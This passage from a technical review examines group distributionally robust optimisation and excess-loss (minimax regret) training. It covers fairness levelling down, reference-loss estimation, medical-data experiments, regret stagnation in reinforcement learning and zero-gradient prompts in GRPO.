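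Some of the gap may simply come from the learning rate, which Bartelds and colleagues tuned for average-loss training and reused for group DRO. Group DRO might have done better with its own. CTC-DRO's advantage over average-loss training is also uncertain on the set in the last table. Over four runs with XLS-R, its worst error rate averaged 34.7%, against 33.2% for average-loss training. On the set with Czech and Mandarin, CTC-DRO lowered the same model's average worst error rate from 76.4% to 58.6%, and all four runs improved.

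The harm to the best language depended on the amount of data. With one hour of data per language, the best language's error rate averaged 3.0% under average-loss training, 3.7% under CTC-DRO and 6.6% under group DRO. With more data, the averages were 7.1%, 7.0% and 6.4%, in the same order, and the differences were not statistically significant.

Smoothing contributed more to CTC-DRO than the new batches did. On the set with German and Japanese, removing smoothing raised the average error rate of MMS from 24.3% to 97.9%, while going back to ordinary batches raised it to 29.5%. At 97.9%, the model had hardly learned to transcribe any language.

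### Levelling down in vision models

Fairness researchers call a similar loss levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues found a more extreme version. They trained networks to recognise 13 attributes in celebrity faces and compared accuracy for men and women. The existing fairness methods they tested, including oversampling, penalties on unequal results and synthetic images, all lowered accuracy for both the worse-served and the better-served group.

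The usual fairness measures did not reveal this. One compares how often the network detects an attribute in each group when the attribute is present. A network that always gives the same answer scores perfectly because it treats both groups equally badly. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by its accuracy on the group it does worst on, which is close to what group DRO optimises.

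The proposed explanation is overfitting. When a large network already fits its training images almost perfectly, a fairness penalty computed on those images has nothing useful to correct, but it can still disrupt training. This differs from a stall, in which a group's training loss is still too high.

More varied data did help. Zietlow and colleagues generated new faces by blending existing ones, and with 10,000 original training images this raised accuracy slightly for the worse-served gender and overall. With four groups, defined by gender and attribute, and 160,000 original images, the result depended on who got the new faces:

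| Training data | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 87.4% | 61.7% |
| New faces for all groups | 87.3% | 61.8% |
| New faces for the current worst group | 85.8% | 68.1% |

Here there was a trade-off, and a gain of six points for the worst group cost less than two points overall.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains levelling down as the result of maximising accuracy while requiring equality. If nothing can raise the worse-served group's accuracy, the way to meet the requirement that loses the least accuracy is to lower the other group's. The paper adds that this need not happen when a model is too simple to treat the groups differently, so large networks are more prone to levelling down. Group DRO does not require equality, and making a better-served group worse never lowers the worst-group loss. But Group DRO does not prevent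 a better-served group from getting worse either, as long as that group's loss stays below the highest group loss.

Small gaps between groups can also mislead when nobody has tried to reduce them. *FairLLaVA* (2026) tested general-purpose and medical vision-language models on chest X-rays and found several with small differences between groups but much lower overall performance than the best models. *OxEnsemble* (2025) warns that in medicine levelling down can be fatal for patients, and recommends a minimum level of performance for the worst-served groups instead of equal performance across groups.

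### Re-evaluations since 2025

Recent comparisons still show large benefits from group DRO when average-loss training fails badly on some group. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* tested income prediction after a shift in education levels. The model trained on average loss was right for 8% of its worst group, and the model trained with group DRO was right for 56%. A method that also allows for changes within each group reached 61% and had the highest average accuracy of the methods tested. Group DRO therefore made some errors that weren't necessary to protect the worst group. These errors may come from fitting each group's training data too closely.

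On five tabular datasets, group DRO was close to the best methods. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports an average worst-group accuracy of 71.8% for group DRO. The paper's own method reached 73.7% with the true groups and 72.6% with estimated groups. A difference of two points in final accuracy could come from any of the three causes.

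Other experiments changed the groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) divided the same data in different ways and found that some divisions helped group DRO, while others lowered worst-group accuracy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) kept the four bird groups but changed which species appeared in the rare groups at test time. Most existing methods then lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy. This failure to generalise to new birds could happen even if every group had reached its attainable loss in training.

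*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) provides the most direct recent test of how group DRO affects the other groups. It compared group DRO with a method that uses less computation and retrains only a network's last layer. Group DRO usually improved accuracy averaged over groups by more, but it often needed several hundred passes through the data, and sometimes more than a thousand. On a simple artificial dataset, the original network misclassified nearly all of the minority examples, while group DRO classified about half of them correctly. The majority groups kept their high accuracy, although the network became less confident in its predictions. Lower confidence raises the cross-entropy of examples that the network already classifies correctly, so a group's loss can rise while its accuracy stays the same.

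## Subtracting what each group can reach

Group DRO compares raw losses, although some groups' losses can fall much further than others'. An obvious repair is to subtract each group's attainable loss before making the comparison. Agarwal and Zhang proposed this in 2022 under the name minimax regret optimisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \big[ L_g(\theta) - L_g^* \big]$$

Training then works on the group that is furthest above its own minimum, whether that minimum is high or low.

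### Why subtracting a constant changes the result

Each attainable loss is a fixed number, so it has no gradient. In average-loss training, where group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data, the subtraction therefore does nothing:

$$\sum_g p_g \big(L_g(\theta) - L_g^*\big) = \sum_g p_g L_g(\theta) - \sum_g p_g L_g^*$$

The last term does not depend on $\theta$, so the same model minimises both objectives. In group DRO, the constants help determine which group is worst, and only that group's gradient is used.

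In the shared-parameter example, the excess losses are $0.1(w-1)^2$ for group 1 and $0.55w^2$ for group 2. Their maximum is smallest where they are equal, at $w \approx 0.30$:

| Training objective | $w$ | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group loss (group DRO) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Worst-group excess loss | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Average loss, equal groups | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.01 |

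Compared with group DRO, excess-loss training raises group 1's loss by 0.05 and lowers group 2's by 0.50. The solution would be the same if group 1's attainable loss were 0 or 6 instead of 0.6. The result is similar for the two groups of patients who test positive, where 50% of one group and 95% of the other have the disease. Group DRO predicts 50% for everyone, while excess-loss training predicts 75%, which puts each group's loss 0.14 above its minimum.

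The training algorithm changes in only one place. With a reference loss $r_g$ as the estimate of the attainable loss, the weight update becomes

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp\big(\eta_q (L_g - r_g)\big)$$

followed by the usual rescaling. In the earlier calculation, a constant gap of 0.4 between two groups' losses drove the better group's weight to zero. If that gap comes entirely from the attainable losses, the excess losses are equal and both weights stay at one half.

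Agarwal and Zhang also prove that, for a model trained on $n$ examples, the worst excess loss is at most the smallest that any permitted model could achieve, plus an error on the order of $B/\sqrt{n}$. $B$ is the largest factor by which a test distribution can increase the share of any kind of example. For waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the bird data, $B$ is about 86, so the guarantee is much weaker for rare groups than for common ones.

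### Calibration constants

Słowik and Bottou allow any constant $r_g$ in place of the attainable loss and call it a calibration coefficient. Several methods are special cases:

| Constant subtracted | Resulting objective |
|---|---|
| 0 | Worst-group loss |
| The group's attainable loss | Worst-group excess loss |
| The group's loss under a common baseline model | Smallest improvement over the baseline |
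| $-C/\sqrt{n_g}$ | Worst-group loss with an allowance for small groups |

The last row is the group-size adjustment that Sagawa and colleagues used on the bird data. It has a minus sign because they added the term instead of subtracting it. This adjustment corrects for overfitting, whereas the attainable loss corrects for difficulty, and a trainer can use both.

An earlier theorem showed that every solution of a worst-group problem is a stationary point for some fixed mixture of the groups. Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse. If $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the loss on some mixture, it is also a local minimum of the calibrated worst-group problem with constants $r_g = L_g(\theta^*)$. Each group's calibrated loss is then zero at $\theta^*$. A nearby model with a lower maximum would need a lower loss on every group, and so a lower loss on the mixture, which contradicts the assumption.

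The proof is short, but the consequence is awkward for anyone who hopes that the worst-group objective will settle what is fair. In the shared-parameter example, average-loss training ends at $w \approx 0.15$ with losses of 0.67 and 0.01. Subtract those two numbers, and calibrated group DRO also ends at 0.15. The right constants can justify any compromise that a fixed weighting produces. Słowik and Bottou conclude that choosing the constants amounts to describing which outcome for each group is acceptable. They recommend five steps:

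1. Identify the groups at risk, and make sure that there is enough data to measure performance on each.
2. For each group in isolation, find the best performance that the chosen kind of model can reach. If the group is small, add examples from other groups at a reduced weight, and tune that weight on the group's own validation data.
3. Decide whether these best performances are acceptable. If they are not, find out why (too little data, poor data or an inadequate model) and fix the cause before going further.
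4. Train one model for all the groups, with the best performances as the constants. This model may have to be larger than any of the single-group models.
5. Deploy it on a trial basis and examine its worst errors for signs of a group that step 1 missed. If there is one, add it and start again.

### Estimating the reference losses

The attainable losses aren't known in advance, and the simplest way to estimate them is to train one model per group. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) does this, using the lowest loss that a model can reach on each group's training data. In linear regression with plenty of data, a group's loss is the variance of its noise plus a term for the distance between the model's coefficients and the group's best ones. Subtracting the group's lowest loss removes exactly the noise variance. For losses that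 curve upwards in every direction, the paper's algorithm shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor at every step.

Training a separate model for each group takes extra data and computing time. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) analyse how much for convex losses in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*. The direct approach trains a model on each of the $m$ groups for $T$ steps, measures each model's loss on $T$ fresh examples, and then runs group DRO with those losses as references for another $T$ steps. It uses $3mT$ examples, and its error shrinks as $\sqrt{(\log m)/T}$, the same rate as for ordinary group DRO. However, someone has to choose $T$ in advance, and there is no usable shared model until the last stage.

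Zhang and colleagues therefore also train all $m+1$ models at the same time. At each step, the method draws one example from each group, uses it to train that group's own model, and updates the group's weight using the difference between the shared model's loss and the group model's loss on that example. Early on, the group models are poor, so the reference losses they provide are too high. This error shrinks fast enough that the method converges almost as quickly as any method can.

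A third approach avoids single-group models altogether. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, consider the squared error and add an adversary $f$ that looks for patterns in the mistakes of the model $h$:

$$\min_h \; \max_g \; \max_f \; \mathbb{E}_g\big[ 2\,(Y - h(X))\,f(X) - f(X)^2 \big]$$

Let $h_0(X)$ be the true average of the label $Y$ for the features $X$. The noise $Y - h_0(X)$ averages to zero for every $X$, so it drops out, and completing the square turns the expression in brackets into

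$$(h_0 - h)^2 - (h_0 - h - f)^2$$

The adversary's best choice is $f = h_0 - h$, which leaves only the squared distance between the model and the truth. If the adversary can use only differences between permitted models, the maximum is exactly the group's excess loss. Either way, nobody has to estimate how noisy the group is. For neural networks, Hastings and colleagues use one adversary network for all groups and give it the group label as an input.

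They tested the methods on the celebrity faces, with the labels of half the dark-haired images replaced by coin flips. The table gives the largest shortfall of any group from the best accuracy possible for it. The running times are from the version without added noise:

| Method | Largest shortfall, noisy labels | Largest shortfall, original labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 28.9 points | 10.0 points | 4.8 hours |
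| Excess loss, one model per group | 10.0 points | 10.0 points | 12.5 hours |
| Adversary network | 10.0 points | 13.3 points | 7.5 hours |

With noisy labels, group DRO performed worse on blond men, even though their labels were all correct. The theory predicts the direction of this result, but its size calls for some caution. With one model per group, the shortfalls for blond men and blond women are identical to two decimal places with and without the noise, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The added training time is clearer, since even with only four groups, the reference models took longer to train than the shared one.

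### References in language modelling

In 2019, Oren and colleagues were already subtracting a baseline loss for each topic. Konti and colleagues describe two later methods that use reference losses to choose training data for language models. DoReMi (2023) sets the proportions of different kinds of text by running group DRO on excess losses, which are the losses that remain after subtracting a reference model's loss on each kind. Sheared LLaMA (2024) uses the same idea to decide how much of each kind to load. Its reference losses come from scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size, or from the source model that it prunes.

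A single reference model's losses reflect one compromise among the groups, so they are generally higher than the loss each group could reach. The converse theorem implies that if the reference model is at a local minimum for its own data mixture, and the new model has the same form, then the reference model already solves the calibrated problem, at least locally. Improving on it would require a larger model, a reference model that had stopped short of its minimum, or a better solution far away. If the reference model does poorly on a rare kind of text, subtracting its high loss there means that the new model could do poorly on that text too.

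### Nested cross-validation

Konti and colleagues estimate each reference from patients whom the model has not seen:

1. Divide the group's training patients into five parts and set one aside.
2. On the other four parts, compare 14 candidate models by a second, three-way split, and choose the best.
3. Train the chosen model on all four parts and measure its loss on the part set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the five parts and average the losses.
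5. Subtract a margin for statistical uncertainty, which is larger for smaller groups, without going below zero.

The scores from step 2 are unsuitable as references because the lowest of 14 noisy scores is usually low partly by luck. Konti and colleagues prove that the average from step 4 tends, if anything, to be too high, because a trained model cannot on average beat the best model of its kind on new patients. The margin in step 5 is meant to offset this. A small group's reference need not depend on its own data alone, because half of the flat candidate models, and one with the same form as the final network, learn from all groups' patients.

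The procedure takes up to 215 training runs per group, although groups can share some of them. That is manageable for small tables of patient data, which Konti and colleagues processed on a laptop. For their largest dataset, they used a simpler estimate without the second split or the margin.

### What a wrong reference does

If a reference is too high, it hides part of the group's excess loss, and the group gets too little weight. If it is too low, the group gets too much. In the shared-parameter example, an error of 0.1 in group 1's reference has the following effect:

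| Reference for group 1 | $w$ | True excess loss, group 1 | True excess loss, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (too low) | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 (too high) | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

If both references were too high by 0.1, nothing would change, because both groups' scores would fall by the same amount. Konti and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let $s$ be the largest error among the references minus the smallest, where a reference that is too low has a negative error. Then the true worst-group excess loss exceeds the best achievable value by at most $s$. In the first and last rows of the table, $s$ is 0.1, so the worst excess loss can be at most 0.15. It is 0.13 in the first row and 0.10 in the last.

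The reference losses can be wrong as long as they are all wrong by the same amount, but in practice the errors are likely to be largest for small groups. A model trained on a group of 100 patients may do poorly because it has so little data, and its loss would then be a poor estimate of what a shared model could achieve for that group.

When a large network memorises its training data, references based on training loss are near zero, so subtracting them gives almost the same objective as ordinary group DRO. References from held-out data avoid this, but the shared model's training loss can then fall below a group's reference. That makes the group's excess loss negative even if the model still does poorly on new patients from that group.

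### Experiments on medical data

Konti and colleagues tested excess-loss training on three datasets where patients differ in the medical information available about them:

- NHANES, a US health survey, has 17,005 adults. The task is to predict cardiovascular disease, and the groups depend on how much of the assessment each person completed.
- Fed-Heart has 920 patients from four hospitals that recorded different measurements. The task is to predict heart disease.
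- EMBED has 128,680 breast-scan records from 22,997 patients. The task is to predict breast density in four classes, and the groups depend on which views each scan includes. The smallest has 65 records and the largest 73,040.

Their network has a separate first stage for each group and a shared final stage. They also added anchors, which are learned reference points, and extra loss terms that pull patients with the same outcome towards the same anchor, whichever group they belong to.

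The headline result is a reduction of up to 79% in worst-group loss and 95% in excess loss. Both figures match the results on a version of EMBED in which no two groups share a view. There, the new method had a worst-group loss of 1.05, compared with 4.98 for a larger network of a different design that gave every group equal weight. The worst excess loss was 0.22, compared with 4.15. Worst-group accuracy was nearly the same, at 58.0% for the new method and 58.8% for the larger network. A cross-entropy near 5 at that accuracy means that the larger network was extremely confident in many wrong answers, so most of the improvement in loss comes from being less confident when wrong.

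The ablation study, which changes one component at a time, shows how little of the 79% comes from the subtraction. With the same network and no anchors, the worst-group loss on this version of EMBED was 3.22 for average-loss training, 1.00 for plain group DRO and 1.02 for excess-loss training. On the original groups, the worst excess losses were as follows:

| Dataset | Average-loss training | Group DRO | Excess loss | Excess loss with anchors |
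|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | 0.328 | 0.275 | 0.264 | 0.280 |
| Fed-Heart | 0.230 | 0.197 | 0.276 | 0.206 |
| EMBED | 2.587 | 0.177 | 0.165 | 0.240 |

The subtraction improved results by about 0.01 on NHANES and EMBED, and Konti and colleagues report no significance test for these differences. They also rearranged the NHANES features to spread the attainable losses further apart. On the rearranged data, the full method did best at 0.278, but a variant trained on raw losses came second at 0.284, ahead of excess loss without anchors at 0.295.

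On Fed-Heart, excess-loss training did clearly worse than group DRO. Konti and colleagues attribute this to unreliable references. The Swiss hospital had only 123 patients, and the uncertainty margin lowered its reference from 0.238 to 0.076. This explanation is incomplete because the final scores use the same references, so excess-loss training did worse on the measure it was minimising. It also had the lower worst-group raw loss (0.558 against 0.589), which is the measure group DRO minimises. The step size for the group weights may have contributed, since Konti and colleagues chose it by raw validation loss for every method. With so few patients, overfitting could also produce this result.

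The simulations described earlier, where the attainable losses are known, give much stronger support. With excess-loss training and even smaller rare groups added to the comparison, the worst excess losses, averaged over six runs, were:

| Simulation | Separate models | Group DRO | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some tests in common, 100 patients in rarest group | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Some tests in common, 30 patients in rarest group | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
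| No tests in common, 100 patients in rarest group | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| No tests in common, 30 patients in rarest group | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

In the last two rows, subtraction removed more than half of the excess loss that group DRO left, and the shared model did as well as separate ones. In the second row, subtraction made almost no difference, because the rarest group had so little data that its raw loss was also the highest, and both methods concentrated on it. Subtraction can help only if it changes which group counts as the worst, which it may rarely have done on the real datasets.

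### A case where raw losses choose better

Agarwal and Zhang themselves give an example in which group DRO makes the better choice. There are three models to choose from, with the following losses (their example has an arbitrarily small number where the table has 0.01):

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Largest loss | Largest excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
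| C | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The lowest attainable loss is 0 for group 1, from model A, and 0.4 for group 2, from model C. Minimising the largest excess over these losses selects model B, while group DRO selects C. Choosing B over C is hard to defend, because it lowers group 1's loss by 0.01 but raises group 2's by 0.5.

Model A causes this result, although neither method selects it. It fits group 1 perfectly but is useless for group 2, so it sets group 1's attainable loss far below what any reasonable shared model can achieve. Without A, group 1's attainable loss would be 0.5, C's largest excess loss would be 0.01, and both methods would select C. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that such cases can arise in practice when the best models for different groups vary greatly, possibly because of overfitting. A team that uses excess loss should therefore check how far the shared model's loss is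 from each group's reference. A large gap on one group may mean that its reference comes from a model that could not work for the other groups.

### Does subtraction excuse poor service?

Suppose a speech recogniser makes many errors on one accent because it was trained on few recordings of that accent, and those were poor. The best model for that accent alone also makes many errors, so its reference loss is high and the excess loss is small. Excess-loss training then puts more weight on other groups, as if the accent were already well served, and the recogniser still doesn't work for people with that accent.

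A reference can set a weak standard. In EMBED, the reference loss for the group with 65 records is 0.90. A model that ignored the scans and predicted the overall class frequencies for every patient would have a loss of about 1.12, if the group has the same mix of classes as the whole dataset. A model only moderately better than that would have no excess loss on this group.

Słowik and Bottou answer this objection with the third of their five steps, which requires someone to judge the references acceptable before training starts. If the best possible recogniser for an accent is not good enough, they see no point in using group DRO in any form, and the team should collect better recordings or change the model. They warn that leaving the problem unfixed exposes the group to the same unfairness in later applications. Making the system worse for the other groups to match is no solution either,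 because people may then abandon it, and interest in building one that works for everybody may fade.

This is a good answer when the group is already at its minimum, since no choice of weights could help it. It is less complete when groups conflict. In the shared-parameter example, excess-loss training raises the worse-off group's loss from 0.60 to 0.65 to benefit a group already doing better. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off could accept both references and still object to that. The answer also depends on people carrying out the third step. A team that skipped it could report equal excess losses for every group and appear to have treated them fairly. Publishing the references alongside the results would make the omission easier to notice.

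### Relative improvement

Excess losses are comparable only if a given reduction in loss means the same thing in every group. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, drop this assumption and measure how much of the possible improvement each group receives. Let $f_0$ be a simple baseline, such as predicting the average outcome for everyone. The relative improvement of group $g$ under a model $f$ is

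$$\rho_g(f) = \frac{L_g(f_0) - L_g(f)}{L_g(f_0) - L_g^*}$$

$\rho_g$ is 0 if the model does no better than the baseline and 1 if the model reaches the group's attainable loss. Training maximises the smallest $\rho_g$.

The main example predicts the incomes of full-time workers in North Dakota from their age, using a linear model and US census data. Age is about ten times as useful for non-white workers as for white workers, measured by how much it can reduce the squared error. The two methods give these relative improvements:

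| Objective | White workers | Non-white workers |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group excess loss | −74% | 82% |
| Relative improvement | 57% | 57% |

Under excess-loss training, white workers get worse predictions than if the model had ignored age. Using relative improvement instead prevents this whenever the baseline is one of the permitted models. The baseline scores 0 for every group, so the model with the highest minimum score cannot score below 0 for any group.

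Whether the second row is fairer depends on what the loss measures. If the possible improvement is 1 unit for white workers and 10 for non-white workers, then moving from the first row to the second reduces the average error for white workers by 1.3 units and increases it for non-white workers by 2.5. If a unit of error does the same harm to everyone, that is a poor exchange. If the units are not comparable, there is a stronger case for relative improvement, because multiplying one group's losses by a constant doesn't change its score. This would help in speech recognition, where long recordings inflate both the losses and the excess losses of some languages. But it would still require knowing each language's attainable loss, which Bartelds and colleagues found no reliable way to estimate.

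Han and colleagues justify the criterion by treating the groups as parties to a negotiation, with the baseline as the outcome if they fail to agree. For two groups, relative improvement is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a classic rule from bargaining theory. It is the only rule that is always Pareto-efficient, treats the groups symmetrically, does not depend on the scale of each group's loss, and never makes a group worse off when more models become available and the other group's best result stays the same. With more than two groups, simply maximizing the smallest $\rho_g$ can be Pareto-inefficient. Han and colleagues suggest choosing among the criteria based on which properties matter, and do not argue that theirs is always best.

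Groups often appear to differ in how much they can improve. Han and colleagues compared two groups in each of 400 settings, one for every combination of a US state, a split by sex or race, and one of four features. In 26% of the settings, one group could improve more than twice as much as the other.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of objective. In the earlier example, every number in the constant group is 0.1, and the coin-toss group has a mean of 0.5. Excess-loss training gives an estimate of 0.3. Relative improvement gives 0.17 if the baseline estimate is 0 and 0.36 if it is 1. If the baseline is 0.3, the estimate stays at 0.3, because any change would harm one of the groups and violate the no-harm guarantee. An efficient but very unequal baseline would also stay unchanged, for the same reason.

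Another weakness is that the denominator, a group's possible improvement, can be small. In the simulated medical data, always giving the three diagnoses equal probability has a loss of 1.10, and the largest group's attainable loss is 1.01, so its possible improvement is 0.09. An error of 0.03 in that group's reference would change the denominator by a third. Han and colleagues' convergence guarantee also weakens as any group's possible improvement approaches zero. The guarantee does not cover networks with far more parameters than they need, and they leave efficient algorithms for many groups to future work.

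## Why excess loss can stall too: evidence from reinforcement learning

Subtracting each group's attainable loss removes the stall in the separate-parameter example. A single model can reach both groups' attainable losses in that example, so the largest excess loss can fall to zero, where neither group can improve further. If no single model can reach every group's attainable loss, the largest excess loss stays above zero, and training on excess loss can stall as group DRO does.

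### Three groups, two of them in conflict

Suppose a model has two parameters, $w$ and $v$, and three groups have these losses:

$$L_1 = (w-1)^2, \qquad L_2 = (w+1)^2, \qquad L_3 = (v-2)^2$$

Each group could reach a loss of 0 if it were the only concern, so its attainable loss is 0 and its excess loss equals its loss. Groups 1 and 2 need different values of $w$, and their best compromise is $w = 0$, where both have an excess loss of 1. Group 3's loss does not depend on $w$ and could reach 0 at $v = 2$, but with $w = 0$ the largest excess loss is 1 for every $v$ between 1 and 3.

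If training starts at $w = v = 0$, group 3 has the highest loss, 4, and $v$ rises until that loss is 1. Training on the exact maximum then stops, because the gradients of groups 1 and 2 cancel when the two groups are weighted equally. Average-loss training with equal-sized groups reaches $w = 0$ and $v = 2$, with losses of 1, 1 and 0.

Better estimates of the attainable losses would not help, because the references in this example are already exact. Each reference is the loss a group could reach alone, but groups 1 and 2 cannot both reach 0 at once. Subtracting 1, 1 and 0 instead would work, since only $w = 0$, $v = 2$ brings all three differences down to zero. But choosing those constants requires knowing how well the groups can do together, which training is supposed to determine.

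### Regret as excess loss

The clearest experiments on this problem come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions in an environment and receives rewards. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, or return. Developers often want one policy for many variations of an environment, called levels, such as mazes with different layouts.

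In unsupervised environment design, an adversary chooses the levels on which the agent trains, often the ones with the highest regret. Regret on a level is the return of the best policy for that level minus the agent's return. If each level is a group and the loss is the negative return, regret is the same as excess loss. The subtraction also has the same purpose, which is to keep training from focusing on levels where the agent can't improve. An adversary that looked for low returns would choose impossible levels, but the regret on those is zero because even the best policy fails.

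In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe how learning can stop anyway, a problem they call regret stagnation. Their main example is a T-shaped maze with a goal at the end of either the left or the right arm, and the agent cannot see which. It gets a reward of 1 for turning the right way and −1 for turning the wrong way, so its best policy is to choose each arm half the time. That gives an average reward of 0 and a regret of 1 on both versions of the maze, and favouring one arm would raise the regret on the version with the goal in the other.

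The adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, which the agent can learn to solve. Reaching the goal in one of these earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, so the regret there is never more than 0.9. The adversary therefore ends up choosing each T-maze half the time and never an ordinary maze, even if the agent cannot solve any of the ordinary mazes. The two T-mazes are like groups 1 and 2 in the example above, and the ordinary mazes are like group 3.

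### Experiments on regret stagnation

Beukman and colleagues tested this against a baseline that stores high-regret levels and trains on them. To rule out estimation error, they calculated the exact regret where they could.

Their simplest test has six levels, and the agent chooses between two actions on each. When every level looked different, one policy could be optimal on all six, and the baseline reduced every regret to zero. They then paired the levels and made the two in each pair look identical. In one pair, the agent wins or loses 1 and the two levels have opposite correct actions, so a regret of 1 is unavoidable. In each of the other two pairs, the correct actions also differ, but the stakes are 0.1 on one level and 0.7 on the other. If the agent chose the correct action for the higher-stakes level seven times out of eight, the largest regret in such a pair would fall to 0.175. The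 adversary soon chose only the pair with a regret of 1, and the agent never reached the best possible regret on the others.

In the maze experiment, half of the newly generated levels were T-mazes. The baseline trained almost entirely on them and did poorly on standard test mazes. In another version, the adversary could blindfold the agent by setting its observations to zero. The baseline trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels but still solved many of the test mazes. Training on some levels can improve performance on others, as it can with groups that share parameters.

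The lever game has 64 levers, one of which is correct. On some levels the agent sees which one it is, and gets 1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. On the other levels the answer is hidden and the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing on a hidden level has a regret of about 19.7, while the regret on a visible level is at most 2. The baseline learned to guess on every level. It was right about one time in 64 on hidden levels, which is the best possible result there, but it also failed on the visible levels. ReMiDi, the method Beukman and colleagues propose, did equally well on hidden levels and solved the visible ones perfectly.

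The last test used simulated walking robots. On some levels the robot had to walk forward while the simulator distorted its movements. On others it had to guess an action that it had no way of knowing, for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. The table gives the average return for walking without distortion after training:

| Robot | Adversary seeks high regret | Adversary seeks low return | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
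| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

The differences between ReMiDi and the baselines are much larger than the variation between runs. The middle column corresponds to group DRO on raw losses, and its results are about as bad as those in the regret column. Subtracting the best possible return made no difference here because the guessing levels have both the lowest returns and the highest regret.

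### The refined game

ReMiDi solves a series of games:

1. Find a policy that minimises the largest regret, together with the adversary's choice of levels.
2. List every sequence of observations and actions that this policy can produce on the chosen levels. From now on the agent must behave the same way whenever it is in one of these sequences.
3. Remove the chosen levels from the adversary's options and play the game again on the rest. The agent may change its behaviour only in situations that are not on the list.
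4. Repeat until the adversary has chosen every level at some stage.

In the maze example, the first game fixes what the agent does in the T-mazes, where it can only guess. The ordinary mazes look different, so the agent can learn to solve them in the second game without changing what it does in a T-maze.

Each round leaves regret unchanged on the levels already removed, because the agent behaves the same way there. The largest regret on the remaining levels cannot rise either, since the agent can always keep its old policy. The final policy therefore still has the smallest possible worst-case regret, but it may not be the best possible policy on the later levels. For example, if an ordinary maze looked exactly like a T-maze at first, the agent would have to toss a coin there too.

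Beukman and colleagues show that minimising regret separately in every situation the agent encounters can ruin the overall guarantee. Suppose an agent must bet \$100 on which of two levels it is in, after seeing a clue that is right 99% of the time. If it follows the clue, its regret is \$2 on either level. But if it considers the worst case only after seeing the clue, and ignores how likely the clue was on each level, its best choice appears to be a coin toss, which has a regret of \$100.

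The method's theory assumes a finite set of levels and an exact solution to each game, which training may never reach. The algorithm must also know which sequences could have occurred on earlier levels. In practice, Beukman and colleagues trained for a fixed time on each of two to four games. They used a single network and updated it only on the parts of a sequence that differed from earlier levels. Because the network shares parameters across situations, this preserves the earlier behaviour only approximately.

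Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to have regret that no policy can remove. They say that stagnation has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks, where one policy can often do well on every level. The usual estimates of regret are also imperfect, and some favour levels where the agent can still improve. The experiments therefore show that the stall can occur and be severe, but not that it is common. Beukman and colleagues expect it to matter more as environments become more complex and estimates of regret improve.

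### Prompts that give language models no gradient

Reinforcement learning for language models has another way to stall. A common method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. (The "group" in its name is this set of answers, not a part of the data.) If answer $j$ has reward $r_j$, its advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

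where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

If the answers to a prompt are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, when each answer is either right or wrong, the gradient is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ of the $G$ answers are right. With eight answers, this factor is 0 for no correct answers, 0.33 for one and 0.5 for four.

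*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested the extreme case, using 190 mathematics problems on which a model's 512 sampled answers were either all correct or all wrong. The advantages vanished, and the main remaining influence on training was a penalty for moving away from the original model.

This is a problem for any method that concentrates on the worst group. If the model fails every prompt in that group, giving the group all the weight stops useful training for every group. A zero gradient also doesn't mean that the group has reached its attainable loss, since the model may not have found a correct answer yet. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) restores a signal on such prompts by also training the model on correct solutions from a stronger teacher. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists other remedies, including discarding these prompts and sampling new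 ones, and building a training signal from the model's uncertainty about each word.

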